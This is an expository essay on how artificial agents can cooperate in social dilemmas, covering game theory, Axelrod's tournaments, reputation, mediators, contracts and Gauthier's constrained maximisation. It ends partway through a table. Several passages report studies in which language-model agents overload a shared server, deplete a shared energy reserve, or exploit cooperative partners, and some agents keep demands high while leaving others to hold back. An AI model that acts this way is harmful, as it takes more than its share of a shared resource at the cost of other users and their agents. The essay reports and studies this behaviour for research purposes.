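# Cooperation among artificial agents in social dilemmas: payoff maximisation, norms and emotions

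## Shared-resource dilemmas and three ways to design an agent for them

A social dilemma is a situation in which each participant gains by acting selfishly, but all of them do worse if everyone does so. Fishing fleets and taxpayers face such dilemmas, and so do computer programs that work for different users but share a server, budget or energy store. One way to design an artificial agent for these dilemmas is to have it seek the highest reward for itself. The designer then relies on game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, to work out when selfish agents will cooperate anyway. The designer can instead give the agent a norm to follow, or internal states that work somewhat like anger and gratitude.

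*Emergent Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) gives a small example in which five agents, which produce images, text, video, code and voice, share a server that can deliver 20 teraflops of computing power (a teraflop is a trillion calculations a second). In each round every agent asks for between 2 and 8 teraflops, and the more it gets, the better its work. If the requests add up to 20 or less, each agent gets what it asked for. If they add up to more, the server throttles everyone, and an agent that asked for x receives x × (20 / total requests)².

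If all five agents ask for 4, the total is 20 and each gets 4. If one of them asks for 8 instead, the total rises to 24, that agent receives about 5.6 and the other four drop to 2.8. If all five ask for 8, each receives 2 and half of the server's capacity is wasted. An agent that backs down alone does even worse, receiving about 1.2 when it asks for 4 and the others ask for 8. The formula makes 8 the best request in any single round, whatever the others do.

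Agents can also share a resource badly without facing a dilemma. In *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity*, Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026) gave language-model agents a choice between two servers. At one point nine jobs remained, the larger server could take six and the smaller one two, and a record showed that the larger server had recovered from a failure. In all 24 runs, all nine agents, running on Anthropic's Claude Haiku 5.5, chose the larger server and left the smaller one idle. Any one agent that switched to the smaller server would have had a certain place instead of a six-in-nine chance. This was not a social dilemma, because switching would have helped both that agent and the group.

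Real cases can mix the two problems. In *Worse Together*, Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026) studied agents that each worked for a different researcher and shared an overnight budget too small for everyone's jobs. With Claude Opus 5, separate agents that could message each other achieved 30% of the best possible value, while a single agent handling all the requests achieved 64%. The users' interests conflicted, but in the larger teams many agents also never acted. In *Open Problems in Cooperative AI*, Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues (2020) expected agents working for different people to be common.

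### The prisoner's dilemma

The best-known social dilemma is the prisoner's dilemma, which has two players and two choices. A prosecutor holds two prisoners in separate cells and offers each a deal for confessing. Each does better by confessing, whatever the other does, but if both confess, both end up worse off than if they had kept silent. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997), Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher are usually credited with the game, which they tested on two colleagues in early 1950, and Albert Tucker added the story about the prisoners.

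To cooperate, in the general version, is to bear a cost for the common benefit, and to defect is to refuse. The payoff is the material reward a player receives, here in points:

| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Player cooperates** | 3 each | 0 for the player, 5 for the partner |
| **Player defects** | 5 for the player, 0 for the partner | 1 each |

A best response is the choice that gives a player the most points, given what the other player does. Defection is the best response whether the partner cooperates (5 points instead of 3) or defects (1 point instead of 0), so it dominates cooperation. A Nash equilibrium is a set of choices from which no player can gain by changing only its own. Mutual defection is a Nash equilibrium because a player who switches alone falls from 1 point to 0, whereas a player who switches alone from mutual cooperation rises from 3 to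 5. The only stable pair of choices therefore gives each player 1 point when both could have had 3. This can happen without either player being confused or misinformed, and each needs to know only its own payoffs.

In *Cooperative Artificial Intelligence*, Baumann (2022) splits the temptation to defect into greed, the gain from exploiting a cooperator (5 − 3 = 2), and fear, the loss avoided by not being exploited (1 − 0 = 1). The prisoner's dilemma has both. In the Stag Hunt, a related game, no player can earn more than the payoff of mutual cooperation, so only fear remains. Mutual cooperation and mutual defection are then both equilibria, and a player that trusts its partner to cooperate has no reason to defect. This matters for design because reassurance can remove fear but not greed.

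### Public goods, common resources and thresholds

A public goods game extends the conflict to a group. Four players each have 10 units and decide whether to put them into a pool. The organiser doubles the pool and shares it equally among all four, including any who put in nothing.

| Players who contribute | Pool after doubling | A contributor ends with | A non-contributor ends with |
|---|---|---|---|
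| 4 | 80 | 20 | – |
| 3 | 60 | 15 | 25 |
| 2 | 40 | 10 | 20 |
| 1 | 20 | 5 | 15 |
| 0 | 0 | – | 10 |

Every player prefers the top row, where each gets 20 units, to the bottom row, where each gets 10. But a lone free-rider gets 25, while the three who contribute get 15 each. Each unit contributed becomes two units for the group, but only half a unit returns to the contributor. A player who contributes all 10 units therefore loses 5, whatever the others give, so keeping the money is the dominant strategy.

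With n players and a multiplier m, a contributor gets back m/n for each unit it contributes. The game is a dilemma when m lies between 1 and n. If m is below 1, the group loses by contributing, and if m is above n, each player profits from its own contribution. If the multiplier stays the same, contributors get back less in larger groups. With doubling, a player who contributes 10 gets back 5 in a group of 4 but only 1 in a group of 20.

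When players share a renewable resource, only what they leave can regrow, so the amount they take in one round affects how much is available in the next. *Draining the Energy Commons* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026) models a shared energy reserve with a capacity of 60 kilowatt-hours. In one version, the reserve regains 11 kilowatt-hours a round when half full, but only about 8 when a quarter full. Overuse therefore depletes the reserve and slows its regrowth. A full reserve does not grow, so taking nothing from it is also wasteful. Cooperation here means taking a moderate amount, which has to be worked out.

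A selfish user also has a reason to hold back, because overuse now leaves less for it later. In Garrett Hardin's classic "tragedy of the commons" (1968), by contrast, herdsmen keep adding cattle to an open pasture until they ruin it. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues calculated what four users would do if each cared only about its own electricity service. When each round counted 95% as much as the one before, the selfish users sustained the reserve in every condition. At 90%, they ran it down in the two conditions where demand exceeded the fastest possible regrowth. The calculation is approximate and allows only simple, unchanging policies, but it shows that selfish users can sustain a commons if they give enough weight to the future.

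In a threshold game, contributions count only if together they reach a target. One example is the collective-risk game, which researchers have also given to language models. If the group misses its target, players risk losing whatever they kept. Suppose four players hold 10 each, the target is 20, and a miss brings a 90% chance of losing everything. If each gives 5, each keeps 5. A player who instead gives nothing makes the group miss and can expect to keep only 1, so giving 5 is the best response when the others do the same. If the others give nothing, no single player can reach 20, and giving is pointless. Both outcomes are therefore Nash equilibria. Greed can still be a motive for giving nothing, because a player whose three partners have already covered the 20 keeps the full 10. The even split also depends on the risk being high enough. If a miss brought only a 40% chance of loss, a player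 who gave nothing could expect to keep 6, and the even split would no longer be an equilibrium.

### Payoff, utility and the three designs

The numbers so far have been payoffs, in points, teraflops or kilowatt-hours. An agent's utility is whatever quantity it maximises, which may differ from its payoff. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory*, the consequence of a game can be money, winning or feeling guilty, and only the players' evaluation of it matters in the theory.

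The difference between payoff and utility can change which game the agents are playing. Suppose both players in the earlier prisoner's dilemma lose 3 units of utility if they defect against a partner that cooperates. The defector still receives 5 points, but its utility is 2, and cooperating would have given it 3. Utilities against a partner that defects are unchanged. The penalty therefore removes the incentive to exploit a cooperator (greed) but not the incentive to defect against a defector (fear), so the agents are in effect playing a Stag Hunt. They still maximise utility as strictly as before, so "utility-maximising agent" is a poor name for the selfish design.

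A payoff maximiser chooses the action it expects to give it the highest payoff. On the shared server, it would predict the other requests, work out its share for each request it could make, and ask for 8 if there were only one round. Over many rounds it might ask for 4, but only while it expected that asking for more would provoke the others and reduce its total payoff.

A norm-based agent follows a rule about what ought to be done, for instance that no agent should request more than a fifth of the capacity. The designer can write the rule into the agent's objective, as with the penalty above, or the group can uphold it by penalising whoever breaks it. Dafoe and colleagues count norms upheld by the group as informal institutions. An agent with this rule can ask for 4 without predicting what others will do, and others can easily predict its request. They can also exploit it. If four other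 agents each ask for 8, the rule-follower ends up with only 1.2.

An emotion-based agent has internal states that build up from events and change what it does. It might keep a number called anger, which goes up whenever the others overload the server and fades in quiet rounds, and ask for 4 while the number is low and 8 when it is high. The name "anger" describes the number's function and doesn't imply that the agent feels anything. The design is modelled on people. Baumann cites social psychology research in which trust and mood, as well as cost-benefit calculation, guided people's behaviour in social dilemmas, and suggests that emotions arguably evolved to help with such situations.

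Any of the three designs can produce reciprocity, which means answering cooperation with cooperation and defection with defection. A payoff maximiser may reciprocate because it expects its partner to do the same, as when both play tit-for-tat (cooperate first, then copy the partner's last move). A norm-based agent may reciprocate because it follows a rule to do so. *Gratefully Received, Gratefully Repaid*, a study of perceived fairness, opens with the rule that one should try to repay others in kind, and connects it with gratitude for good turns and anger at bad ones. Those two emotions are enough to make an emotion-based agent reciprocate.

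Research on animals suggests that reciprocity can work through simple mechanisms. The simplest in *Reciprocity*, a review of the subject, is a hard-wired response that returns help at once. A slightly more demanding one attaches a general tag to each partner, such as "was nice", without tracking amounts. *An evolutionary Ockham's razor to reciprocity* argues that an emotional record of favours received is enough, without any forecast of future rewards. Such a record may not be enough everywhere, because in *Emotional Bookkeeping and High Partner Selectivity*, a computer model of primate groups, animals came to return friendly behaviour to particular partners only if they were also choosy about partners.

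All this makes the designs hard to tell apart from outside. One test is to announce which round will be the last. A payoff maximiser defects in that round because no one can retaliate afterwards, an agent with a rule of repayment still follows it, and an emotion-based agent acts on whatever gratitude or anger it has accumulated.

### Objective, decision and behaviour

Debates about these designs often confuse what an agent is built to pursue, how it decides, and how it behaves. "Payoff maximiser" describes what the agent pursues, while "emotion-based" describes how it decides. A designer who cared only about payoff might still choose an anger variable because it takes little computation and deters exploitation. A norm can be part of the agent's objective or a rule of thumb that saves it a calculation. The choice between maximising payoff and having emotions is therefore partly a false one,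 because an agent can do both.

Behaviour is a poor guide to the other two. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues told language-model agents to maintain their own electricity service, and did not tell them to preserve the shared reserve. In the scarcest condition the reserve was on average 39% to 58% below the level at which it regrows fastest, depending on the model. An observer might blame the selfish objective. But the patient selfish users in the calculation had much the same objective and no shortfall at all, so the likelier culprit is how the agents decided, with too little weight on later rounds. (The match is loose, since the agents had an instruction in words and the calculation had a formula.)

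Stating an objective also doesn't guarantee that the agent will pursue it. On the 20-teraflop server, Huang and colleagues tried one prompt that prioritised the agent's own task and another that prioritised avoiding overload. The second led to less waste, but the overloads continued, and some agents kept their requests high and left it to the others to hold back.

### How strategies spread

Game theorists also study which strategies last when many agents with different strategies meet. Evolutionary models do this without assuming that the agents reason well. In one version, described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Evolutionary Game Theory* (2002), each player picks another at random and compares payoffs. If the other earned more, the player adopts its strategy with a probability proportional to the difference. This kind of copying also happens outside biology, for example when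 developers replace an agent that earns little with a more successful one.

A strategy "invades" a population if a few users of it outearn the rest. In a large population where 99% cooperate, 1% defect and members are matched at random in the prisoner's dilemma above, cooperators average 2.97 points and defectors 4.96, so defection spreads. Defectors earn more than cooperators at every mixture, so the population moves towards universal defection, where everyone earns 1 point, down from an average of nearly 3. A few cooperators cannot then invade, because they earn close to 0. Players copy strategies according to their payoffs, not the players' utility, so the agent with a penalty for exploiting others could maximise its own utility perfectly and still disappear.

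Whether cooperation survives depends heavily on who meets whom. Martin Nowak and Robert May placed players on a grid where each met only its neighbours. Defection took over within a few generations when the temptation to defect was large, but cooperators and defectors coexisted when it was small, even though defection was still the dominant strategy in every encounter.

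## How agents that maximise their own payoff can come to cooperate

Payoff maximisers defect in a single prisoner's dilemma, but they will cooperate if something makes defection less rewarding than cooperation. This can happen when they meet the same partner again, when their past behaviour is on public record, when a third party plays on their behalf, or when there is a contract with payments attached. A designer who takes this approach changes the agents' situation but leaves them selfish.

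One advantage of payoff maximisers is that a designer who knows the payoffs can predict their behaviour, and can change it by changing the payoffs. They are also hard to exploit, because they stop cooperating once cooperation no longer raises their own payoff.

Making cooperation profitable also requires little of developers. Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out in *CoopEval* that prompting or training a language model to be considerate works only if its user or developer chooses to do so. If cooperation is profitable, it can also spread to agents whose developers never thought about it or were willing to take advantage of others. Users also have no reason to replace a cooperative agent with a more selfish one if the selfish one earns less.

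### Tit-for-tat and Axelrod's tournaments

In the 1980s Robert Axelrod invited people to submit computer programs that would play the prisoner's dilemma against each other over many rounds, with the payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0 used above. Each program played every other program, a copy of itself and a program that moved at random, and the highest average score won. The first tournament drew 14 entries. Tit-for-tat, submitted by Anatol Rapoport, won by cooperating first and then copying its partner's last move. The second tournament had 63 programs, some from readers of hobbyist computer magazines. Although the entrants could study the earlier results, tit-for-tat won again.

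Tit-for-tat cannot outscore any partner in a match. It defects only after its partner has, so it never exploits the partner more often than the partner exploits it, and it can lose by at most 5 points. It won because it did well with many different partners, whereas the matches in which other programs beat their partners were often low-scoring. Axelrod concluded that a successful program never defects first, retaliates when its partner defects, forgives afterwards, doesn't try to beat its partner and is simple. *Evolutionary games on graphs*, a review of the field, adds that a partner can easily recognise and predict tit-for-tat, and will then find that cooperating is the best reply.

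Tit-for-tat is a fixed rule that doesn't calculate payoffs, so the tournaments tested which rule a designer who cares only about payoff should install. The answer depends on the other entrants. Knight, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Reviving, reproducing, and revisiting Axelrod's second tournament*, got the original programs working again and reran the second tournament 25,000 times. Tit-for-tat won about 63% of the reruns. A program by Otto Borufsen won another 31%. It plays much like tit-for-tat but tries to break out of cycles of retaliation and stops cooperating with partners that seem random or hostile. Axelrod ran the tournament only once, so he might have announced a different winner by chance.

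Tit-for-tat also benefited from the other entries. Programs cooperated on 75% of moves, and many entrants had designed theirs to resemble tit-for-tat or cooperate with it. When Knight and colleagues flipped 1% of moves at random to simulate mistakes, tit-for-tat fell behind Borufsen's program, which came tenth. In a tournament of 272 strategies, most of them from a modern library, Borufsen's program came 16th, the highest of the original entries. Most of the strategies above it had been trained automatically. They cooperated with each other and exploited weaker opponents, so a little envy helped them score well.

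### When repetition makes cooperation pay

Suppose that after every round the players meet again with probability δ. A player that always cooperates with a cooperative partner gets 3 points now, 3 more with probability δ, 3 more with probability δ², and so on, for an expected total of 3/(1 − δ).

Now suppose the partner retaliates permanently, meaning that it cooperates until the first defection and then defects for ever. A player that defects gets 5 points once and 1 point in every later round, for a total of 5 + δ/(1 − δ). Cooperating is at least as good if

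3/(1 − δ) ≥ 5 + δ/(1 − δ).

Multiplying both sides by 1 − δ gives 3 ≥ 5 − 4δ, so δ must be at least 1/2. At a probability of 1/2, the game lasts two rounds on average.

A partner can exploit tit-for-tat's forgiveness by alternating between defection and cooperation. It gets 5 when it defects and 0 when it cooperates, because tit-for-tat is then retaliating. Its expected total is 5 + 5δ² + 5δ⁴ + …, or 5/(1 − δ²), where δ is the probability of another round. Steady cooperation is at least as good if 3/(1 − δ) ≥ 5/(1 − δ²), which simplifies to 3(1 + δ) ≥ 5. This requires δ to be at least 2/3, so the game must last at least three rounds on average.

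| Probability of another round | Always cooperate | Defect against a permanent retaliator | Alternate against tit-for-tat |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 6 | 6 | 6.7 |
| 0.6 | 7.5 | 6.5 | 7.8 |
| 2/3 | 9 | 7 | 9 |
| 0.8 | 15 | 9 | 13.9 |

If a game has a 60% chance of continuing after each move, the threat of permanent retaliation is enough to keep a payoff maximiser cooperating. Tit-for-tat punishes defection more mildly, so it needs a chance higher than 60% to have the same effect. The rules Axelrod announced for his second tournament set the chance at 99.65%, far above what either strategy requires.

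These calculations no longer hold if the players know which round is the last. In round 200 of a 200-round game, nobody can retaliate afterwards, so both players defect whatever has happened before. If each player knows that the other reasons this way, their choices in round 199 have no effect on round 200, so they defect there too, and the same reasoning extends back to round 1. Axelrod's first tournament had a fixed length, but for the second he chose five game lengths in advance and did not tell the players what they were. Software agents face this problem in practice when both sides know when one of them will shut down.

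Repetition makes cooperation possible but not certain. Constant mutual defection remains an equilibrium however long the game is expected to last, and lopsided arrangements can be equilibria too. For example, one player might defect every third round while the other always cooperates, so that they average 3.67 and 2 points. If the alternative is permanent mutual defection at 1 point each, and the game is likely to last long enough, the second player is better off accepting this. The theory doesn't determine which equilibrium the players will reach. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing* gives the example of two countries that leave a dispute to their representatives. Even if the representatives are brilliant strategists, they may fail to settle on the same equilibrium, and war remains possible.

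### Selfish learners on a simulated commons

Perolat, Leibo and colleagues (2017), in *A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of common-pool resource appropriation*, tested whether selfish agents that know none of this theory would learn to cooperate by trial and error. The agents collected apples on a map. Apples grew back faster where more of them remained nearby, and a patch picked clean stayed bare until the game restarted. Each agent learned only from the apples it collected itself. It could also fire a beam that removed another agent from the game for 25 steps, but it got no direct reward for doing so.

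For roughly the first 900 games the agents moved at random and apples stayed plentiful. Then they became good at harvesting and the commons collapsed. At the low point they stripped the map about halfway through each game, and so collected less than half as many apples as they had by moving at random. A group of learners can thus get worse results as each member gets more skilful. This didn't happen to a single agent on its own map, which learned to harvest sustainably.

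After about 1,500 games the harvest began to recover, and it eventually rose slightly above its original level. The agents had learned to use the beam to keep rivals away from scarce apples, and later from plentiful ones too. Fewer agents were therefore harvesting at any moment, so the apples could grow back. When Perolat and colleagues disabled the beam, the agents harvested much less sustainably.

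This is at best a loose form of cooperation. In a version where only one of twelve agents had the beam, that agent took over a territory and kept it healthy while the others depleted the rest of the map. On maps with walls, where territory was easier to defend, incomes became more unequal. Using the beam also replaced one social dilemma with another. The researchers estimated its payoffs after 3,000 games and found that each agent did better by using it, whatever the others did, but the group as a whole would have done best with seven agents not using it.

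### Reputation

Direct retaliation doesn't work against a partner an agent will never meet again. Reputation can replace it if future partners can see what an agent has done. The simplest rule is to defect against any agent that defected in its last interaction, but an agent that punishes a defector this way looks like a defector itself and gets punished in turn.

Tewolde and colleagues describe a rule that avoids this. Every agent starts with a good label and loses it permanently if it defects against a partner whose label is good. It keeps its good label if it defects against a partner whose label is bad. Agents then cooperate with good partners and defect against bad ones. An agent that defects against a good partner gets 5 points once and 1 point from every partner afterwards, the same as against a permanent retaliator, so the condition is again that δ is at least 1/2.

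The rule needs a lot of information. To judge whether a past defection was justified, an agent must know the label of the partner defected against, which depends on that partner's own history, and so on. Baumann notes that reputation supports cooperation only if it is accurate and widely known. Extending the calculation shows how widely. Suppose each later partner has a probability q of knowing about a defection, and cooperates if it doesn't know. The defector then gets 1 point from those who know and 5 from those who don't, so cooperating is better only if δ × q is at least 1/2. With an 80% chance of another round (δ = 0.8), each new partner must have at least a 62.5% chance of knowing.

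### Mediators and contracts

A mediator is a third party that agents can ask to play for them. Monderer and Tennenholtz (2006) define it as reliable but unable to enforce anything, so an agent can always ignore it and play directly. For the prisoner's dilemma, a mediator can announce the following rule. If both players delegate to it, it cooperates for both. If only one does, it defects on that player's behalf. A player's points are then:

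| | Partner delegates | Partner cooperates directly | Partner defects directly |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Player delegates** | 3 | 5 | 1 |
| **Player cooperates directly** | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| **Player defects directly** | 1 | 5 | 1 |

Delegating is never worse than the other choices, and it is strictly better when the partner delegates. Two payoff maximisers can therefore earn 3 points each in a game played only once, without trusting each other, though both have to trust the mediator.

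The mediator in *Improving Social Welfare While Preserving Autonomy via a Pareto Mediator* (2021) does not need a rule written for each game. Each agent submits the action it would take and says whether it wants to delegate. The mediator then looks for the actions that give the delegating agents the highest total payoff without leaving any of them worse off. Traffic is a natural use for mediators. Rozenfeld and Tennenholtz showed in *Routing Mediators* that mediators of a certain type can produce fair and efficient outcomes from which no group of users would gain by deviating.

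A contract changes the payoffs. Suppose two players sign an agreement that anyone who defects gives the other player 3 points. If both defect, the transfers cancel out.

| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Player cooperates** | 3 | 0 + 3 = 3 |
| **Player defects** | 5 − 3 = 2 | 1 |

Cooperation is now the best reply to either choice, as it would be with any payment above 2 points. The built-in penalty in the previous section was also 3 points, but it removed only greed, because an exploited cooperator still got nothing. Here the exploited player receives the 3 points, which removes fear as well. Signing is worthwhile because the players can expect 3 points each with the contract and 1 each without it. Both players have to sign, however. Tewolde and colleagues cite earlier work showing that payments each player promises on its own don't produce cooperation in the prisoner's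 dilemma.

Contracts may also help with the problem of too many equilibria. In *Get It in Writing*, Christoffersen, Haupt and Hadfield-Menell (2022) proved that if agents can observe the whole state of the game and have a rich enough choice of contracts, every subgame-perfect equilibrium maximises the group's total payoff. An equilibrium is subgame-perfect if no player would want to change its plan at any point in the game, including points the players never expected to reach. However, contracts of this type can divide the gains very unequally. The result also depends on how the agents agree on a contract. In the version that Tewolde and colleagues tested, rejecting every contract and defecting is still an equilibrium.

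### Testing the mechanisms on language models

Tewolde and colleagues compared the four mechanisms using language models told to maximise their own points. The models were Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT 5.2, GPT-4o, Qwen3-30B and two versions of Gemini 3 Flash, one with step-by-step reasoning and one without. All now have more capable successors. Each model played with every other model and with copies of itself, and together they made more than 50,000 decisions.

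They used four dilemmas: a prisoner's dilemma, a three-player public goods game, a traveller's dilemma and a trust game. In the traveller's dilemma, two sellers each name a price from 2 to 5. The lower-priced seller gains at the other's expense, so each wants to undercut the other until both are at 2. In the trust game, one player decides whether to invest more money with a partner, and the partner decides whether to share the returns.

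Under repetition, the models played with the same partners, had an 80% chance of another round, and could see the last three rounds. Under reputation, partners changed every round. One version showed each model its partner's record, and a fuller version also showed the records of that partner's past partners. For mediators and contracts, each model proposed a design, the players voted, and the winning design applied if they chose to use it.

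The next table gives the average payoff as a percentage of the possible gain from cooperation, where 0 means everyone defects and 100 means everyone cooperates. The figures for single games are recalculated from the published scores.

| | Prisoner's dilemma | Public goods | Traveller's dilemma | Trust game | All four | All four, after selection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No mechanism | 10 | 3 | 6 | 9 | 7 | 2 |
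| Repetition | 77 | 33 | 36 | 89 | 59 | 99 |
| Reputation, partner's record | 41 | 17 | 4 | 67 | 32 | – |
| Reputation, fuller record | 36 | 10 | 2 | 43 | 23 | – |
| Mediators | 83 | 47 | 67 | 81 | 70 | 100 |
| Contracts | 84 | 88 | 71 | 78 | 80 | 100 |

Without a mechanism, all the models except GPT-4o, the oldest, defected almost every time. Contracts and mediators worked best. Repeating the game worked well in the prisoner's dilemma and the trust game but recovered only about a third of the gain in the other two, and cooperation dropped sharply once partners changed. The mechanisms differ most clearly in the public goods game because, with three players, retaliating against a free-rider also hurts the cooperator, while a contract can charge the free-rider alone.

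The last column comes from a simulation in which users gradually switched to the models that scored best. Without a mechanism, this selection drove out the more cooperative GPT-4o and reduced the small gains that remained. With repetition, mediators or contracts, it pushed cooperation to nearly 100%. The method doesn't work for reputation. This is good evidence that profitable cooperation can survive selection, at least among these six models. Much of the improvement came from weaker models losing users. GPT-4o sometimes identified delegating as its best choice but still picked at random, to "stay unpredictable".

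The results give less support to the claim that incentives make agents predictable. Tewolde and colleagues proved that full cooperation can be an equilibrium under repetition, mediators, contracts and reputation with full records, and that simple strategies are enough to sustain it. The models, however, recovered only 23% to 80% of the gain from cooperation. The fuller record should help in theory, but it made the results worse. In the prisoner's dilemma with partners' records, the average score rose from 1.32 to 1.54 points when the chance of another round fell from 90% to 70%, although a shorter future gives a selfish player less reason to cooperate. Under reputation, the models cooperated less with a partner that had just cooperated than with a newcomer with no record. The payoffs show which outcomes could last, but a language model told to maximise its points does so only roughly.

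The mechanisms also did not protect every agent from exploitation, so an agent can do badly even when the group average is high. In the public goods game with contracts, Claude Sonnet 4.5 averaged 0.85 points, less than the 1 point it would have had if everyone had defected. Qwen3-30B averaged 1.78, more than the 1.5 each player gets from full cooperation. The figures varied a lot between runs, and Tewolde and colleagues attribute the exploitation to Claude sometimes being "overly nice" when it has a contract.

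### Enforcement, mistakes and one-off encounters

These mechanisms can be criticised for assuming that someone can be relied on to collect payments or carry out the mediator's rule, an assumption that seems to remove most of the problem. The criticism is fair for contracts, which need an enforcer. It applies less to mediators, which must follow their stated rule but need no power over anyone, and hardly at all to repetition, where the players themselves retaliate.

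Agents may also need an enforcer only for a while. Baumann trained a planning agent that watched learning agents play and gave them extra rewards and penalties to steer them towards cooperation. In some games the learners kept cooperating after he switched the planner off, and in others they needed continued incentives, though these became smaller over time. This roughly matches theory, since mutual cooperation is already an equilibrium in a Stag Hunt and the learners only need help to reach it, whereas in a one-round prisoner's dilemma the temptation to defect returns as soon as the incentives stop. Somebody still has to set up and run the planner, the mediator or the records, and because everyone benefits no matter who provides them, that can be a social dilemma too.

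Another objection is that agents often can't see clearly what others have done. Tit-for-tat copes badly with this. If one of two tit-for-tat players defects by accident, the other retaliates, the first retaliates in turn, and they alternate defections until another accident changes the pattern. In a long enough game they spend a quarter of their time in each of the four possible combinations of moves, however rare the accidents are, and average 2.25 points a round instead of 3. If δ is above 2/3, a payoff maximiser does better to forgive a tit-for-tat partner's accidental defection than to start this cycle, by the same calculation that showed alternating to be unprofitable.

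Forgiving strategies are the usual remedy, and they seem to sacrifice little payoff. One version of tit-for-tat ignores about a third of defections. When Knight and colleagues added a group of later strategies to Axelrod's field, with no accidental moves, that version came third and ordinary tit-for-tat fourth. Other versions replace the fixed rate of forgiveness with something like an emotion that fades. Forgiveness helps with occasional mistakes but not with actions that nobody can observe. A contract about requests for computing power is easy to check because a server can log every request, but a contract that requires an agent to try hard on a joint task is much harder to check. None of the four mechanisms solves this problem.

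Finally, many encounters happen only once. Mediators and contracts work without repetition, and reputation requires only that the agent meet somebody again, though the language models made poor use of it. The players can also create repetition. *Evolutionary games on graphs* recommends dividing a single large exchange into many small ones with an uncertain end, so that tit-for-tat can work. Two agents trading data for computing time could hand over a little at a time, so that each would risk only one instalment. Keeping the end uncertain is difficult, because if both agents know the size of the whole trade, they also know which instalment is the last.

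## The argument that a maximiser gains by binding itself to cooperate

David Hume described two farmers whose corn ripens a day apart. Each needs the other's help with the harvest, but the one who gets help first has nothing to gain by returning it the next day. The neighbour foresees this and stays at home, so both lose their crops. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats the story as a prisoner's dilemma in which the players move in turn. A contract would solve the problem, and so might the prospect of many more harvests. It would also help if the first farmer were the kind of person who repays favours, provided the neighbour could tell.

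The philosopher David Gauthier built a theory on this idea in *Morals by Agreement* (1986), comparing two kinds of agent. A straightforward maximiser is the payoff maximiser of the earlier sections. A constrained maximiser also wants a high payoff for itself, but it cooperates with partners it expects to cooperate, even when it could gain by defecting, and defects against everyone else. More exactly, as Sugden explains in *On David Gauthier’s Theories of Coordination and Cooperation*, it plays its part in the joint plan that the players agreed on, or would have agreed on if they could have signed binding contracts. It does so only if it has assurance that the others will play theirs.

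A constrained maximiser gives up the chance to exploit cooperative partners. In return, other constrained maximisers cooperate with it, but they would not cooperate with a straightforward maximiser they recognised. Whether it gains overall depends on how well the agents can recognise each other.

### When constraint pays

Gauthier's version of the prisoner's dilemma is played once. A player gets 1 for exploiting a cooperator, 2/3 if both cooperate, 1/3 if both defect and 0 for cooperating with a defector. Three probabilities matter:

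- r is the chance of meeting a constrained maximiser.
- p is the chance that two constrained maximisers recognise each other and so cooperate.
- q is the chance that a straightforward maximiser fools a constrained one and exploits it.

Both kinds of agent start from 1/3, the payoff when nobody cooperates. A constrained maximiser gains another 1/3 if it meets one of its own kind and they recognise each other, which has probability r × p. It loses its 1/3 if it meets a straightforward maximiser and misjudges it, which has probability (1 − r) × q. Its expected payoff is therefore

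1/3 + rp/3 − (1 − r)q/3.

A straightforward maximiser gains 2/3 whenever it meets a constrained maximiser and fools it, so it can expect

1/3 + 2rq/3.

Constraint pays if rp − (1 − r)q is greater than 2rq. Moving all the q terms to one side gives rp > (1 + r)q, or

p/q > (1 + r)/r.

If half the population are constrained maximisers, r is 1/2, and p must be more than three times q for them to do better than straightforward maximisers. For example, if constrained maximisers recognise each other 60% of the time (p) and straightforward maximisers fool them 10% of the time (q), constrained maximisers average 0.42 and straightforward ones 0.37. If straightforward maximisers fool them 30% of the time, the averages are 0.38 and 0.43. At 20%, the averages are equal.

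| Share of constrained maximisers | p must be more than |
|---|---|
| 10% | 11 times q |
| 25% | 5 times q |
| 50% | 3 times q |
| 75% | 2.3 times q |
| Nearly 100% | 2 times q |

The requirement is much stricter when constrained maximisers are rare, because they then have few partners to cooperate with and meet many players who might exploit them. With p at 60% and q at 10%, they do worse than straightforward maximisers whenever they make up less than a fifth of the population. A few of them could not spread through a population of straightforward maximisers, though a large enough group could grow until it took over. Gauthier accepted this and wrote that in a world of straightforward maximisers "it would not pay to be a constrained maximizer". He thought constraint was worthwhile among real people because enough of them were constrained and they were sufficiently "translucent", meaning that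 others could judge their dispositions well enough. Sugden points out that this part of the case rests on informal speculation.

The formula leaves out one kind of mistake, in which a constrained maximiser takes another for a straightforward maximiser and defects while the other cooperates. Franssen (1994), in *Constrained maximization reconsidered*, improved the argument by allowing for such mistakes. With Gauthier's payoffs, they do constrained maximisers no harm on average, because the defector gets 1 and the cooperator 0, and their average of 1/2 is better than the 1/3 each would get if both defected.

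Franssen's other criticism is more damaging. Gauthier asks which disposition an agent should choose while everyone else's stays fixed. Franssen argues that this fits a single actor joining a population of simple rule-followers, but not a population of rational agents who are all making the same choice. If two such agents choose at the same time, neither can treat r as known. Suppose both choose constraint. Each expects 1/3 + p/3, and switching alone would bring 1/3 + 2q/3, so neither wants to switch as long as p is more than twice q. But if both choose straightforward maximisation, neither wants to switch alone, because that would bring only the risk of exploitation. Choosing a disposition is therefore a Stag Hunt. Constraint removes the temptation to exploit a cooperator (greed) but not the risk of being exploited (fear), unless q is zero and nobody can fool a constrained maximiser.

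### Danielson's programs

In *Artificial Morality*, Danielson (1992) built agents of this kind as computer programs and ran them against each other in tournaments. Philipps (1994), in *Artificial Morality and Artificial Law*, explains that each program could recognise the other's strategy before moving. No program could be fooled, so the outcome depended on how each one used its knowledge.

Danielson's conditional cooperator, a version of Gauthier's constrained maximiser, cooperates with any partner that will cooperate with it. His reciprocal cooperator cooperates only if its partner would match its move, whether that move is to cooperate or to defect. It therefore exploits unconditional cooperators, which would cooperate even if it defected. Philipps compares the conditional cooperator to a merchant who sells at a fair price to every customer who pays, and the reciprocal cooperator to one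 who sells at a fair price only to customers who bargain.

The table shows what each agent earns against each partner, with Gauthier's payoffs multiplied by three to give 3, 2, 1 and 0.

| | Unconditional cooperator | Unconditional defector | Conditional cooperator | Reciprocal cooperator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
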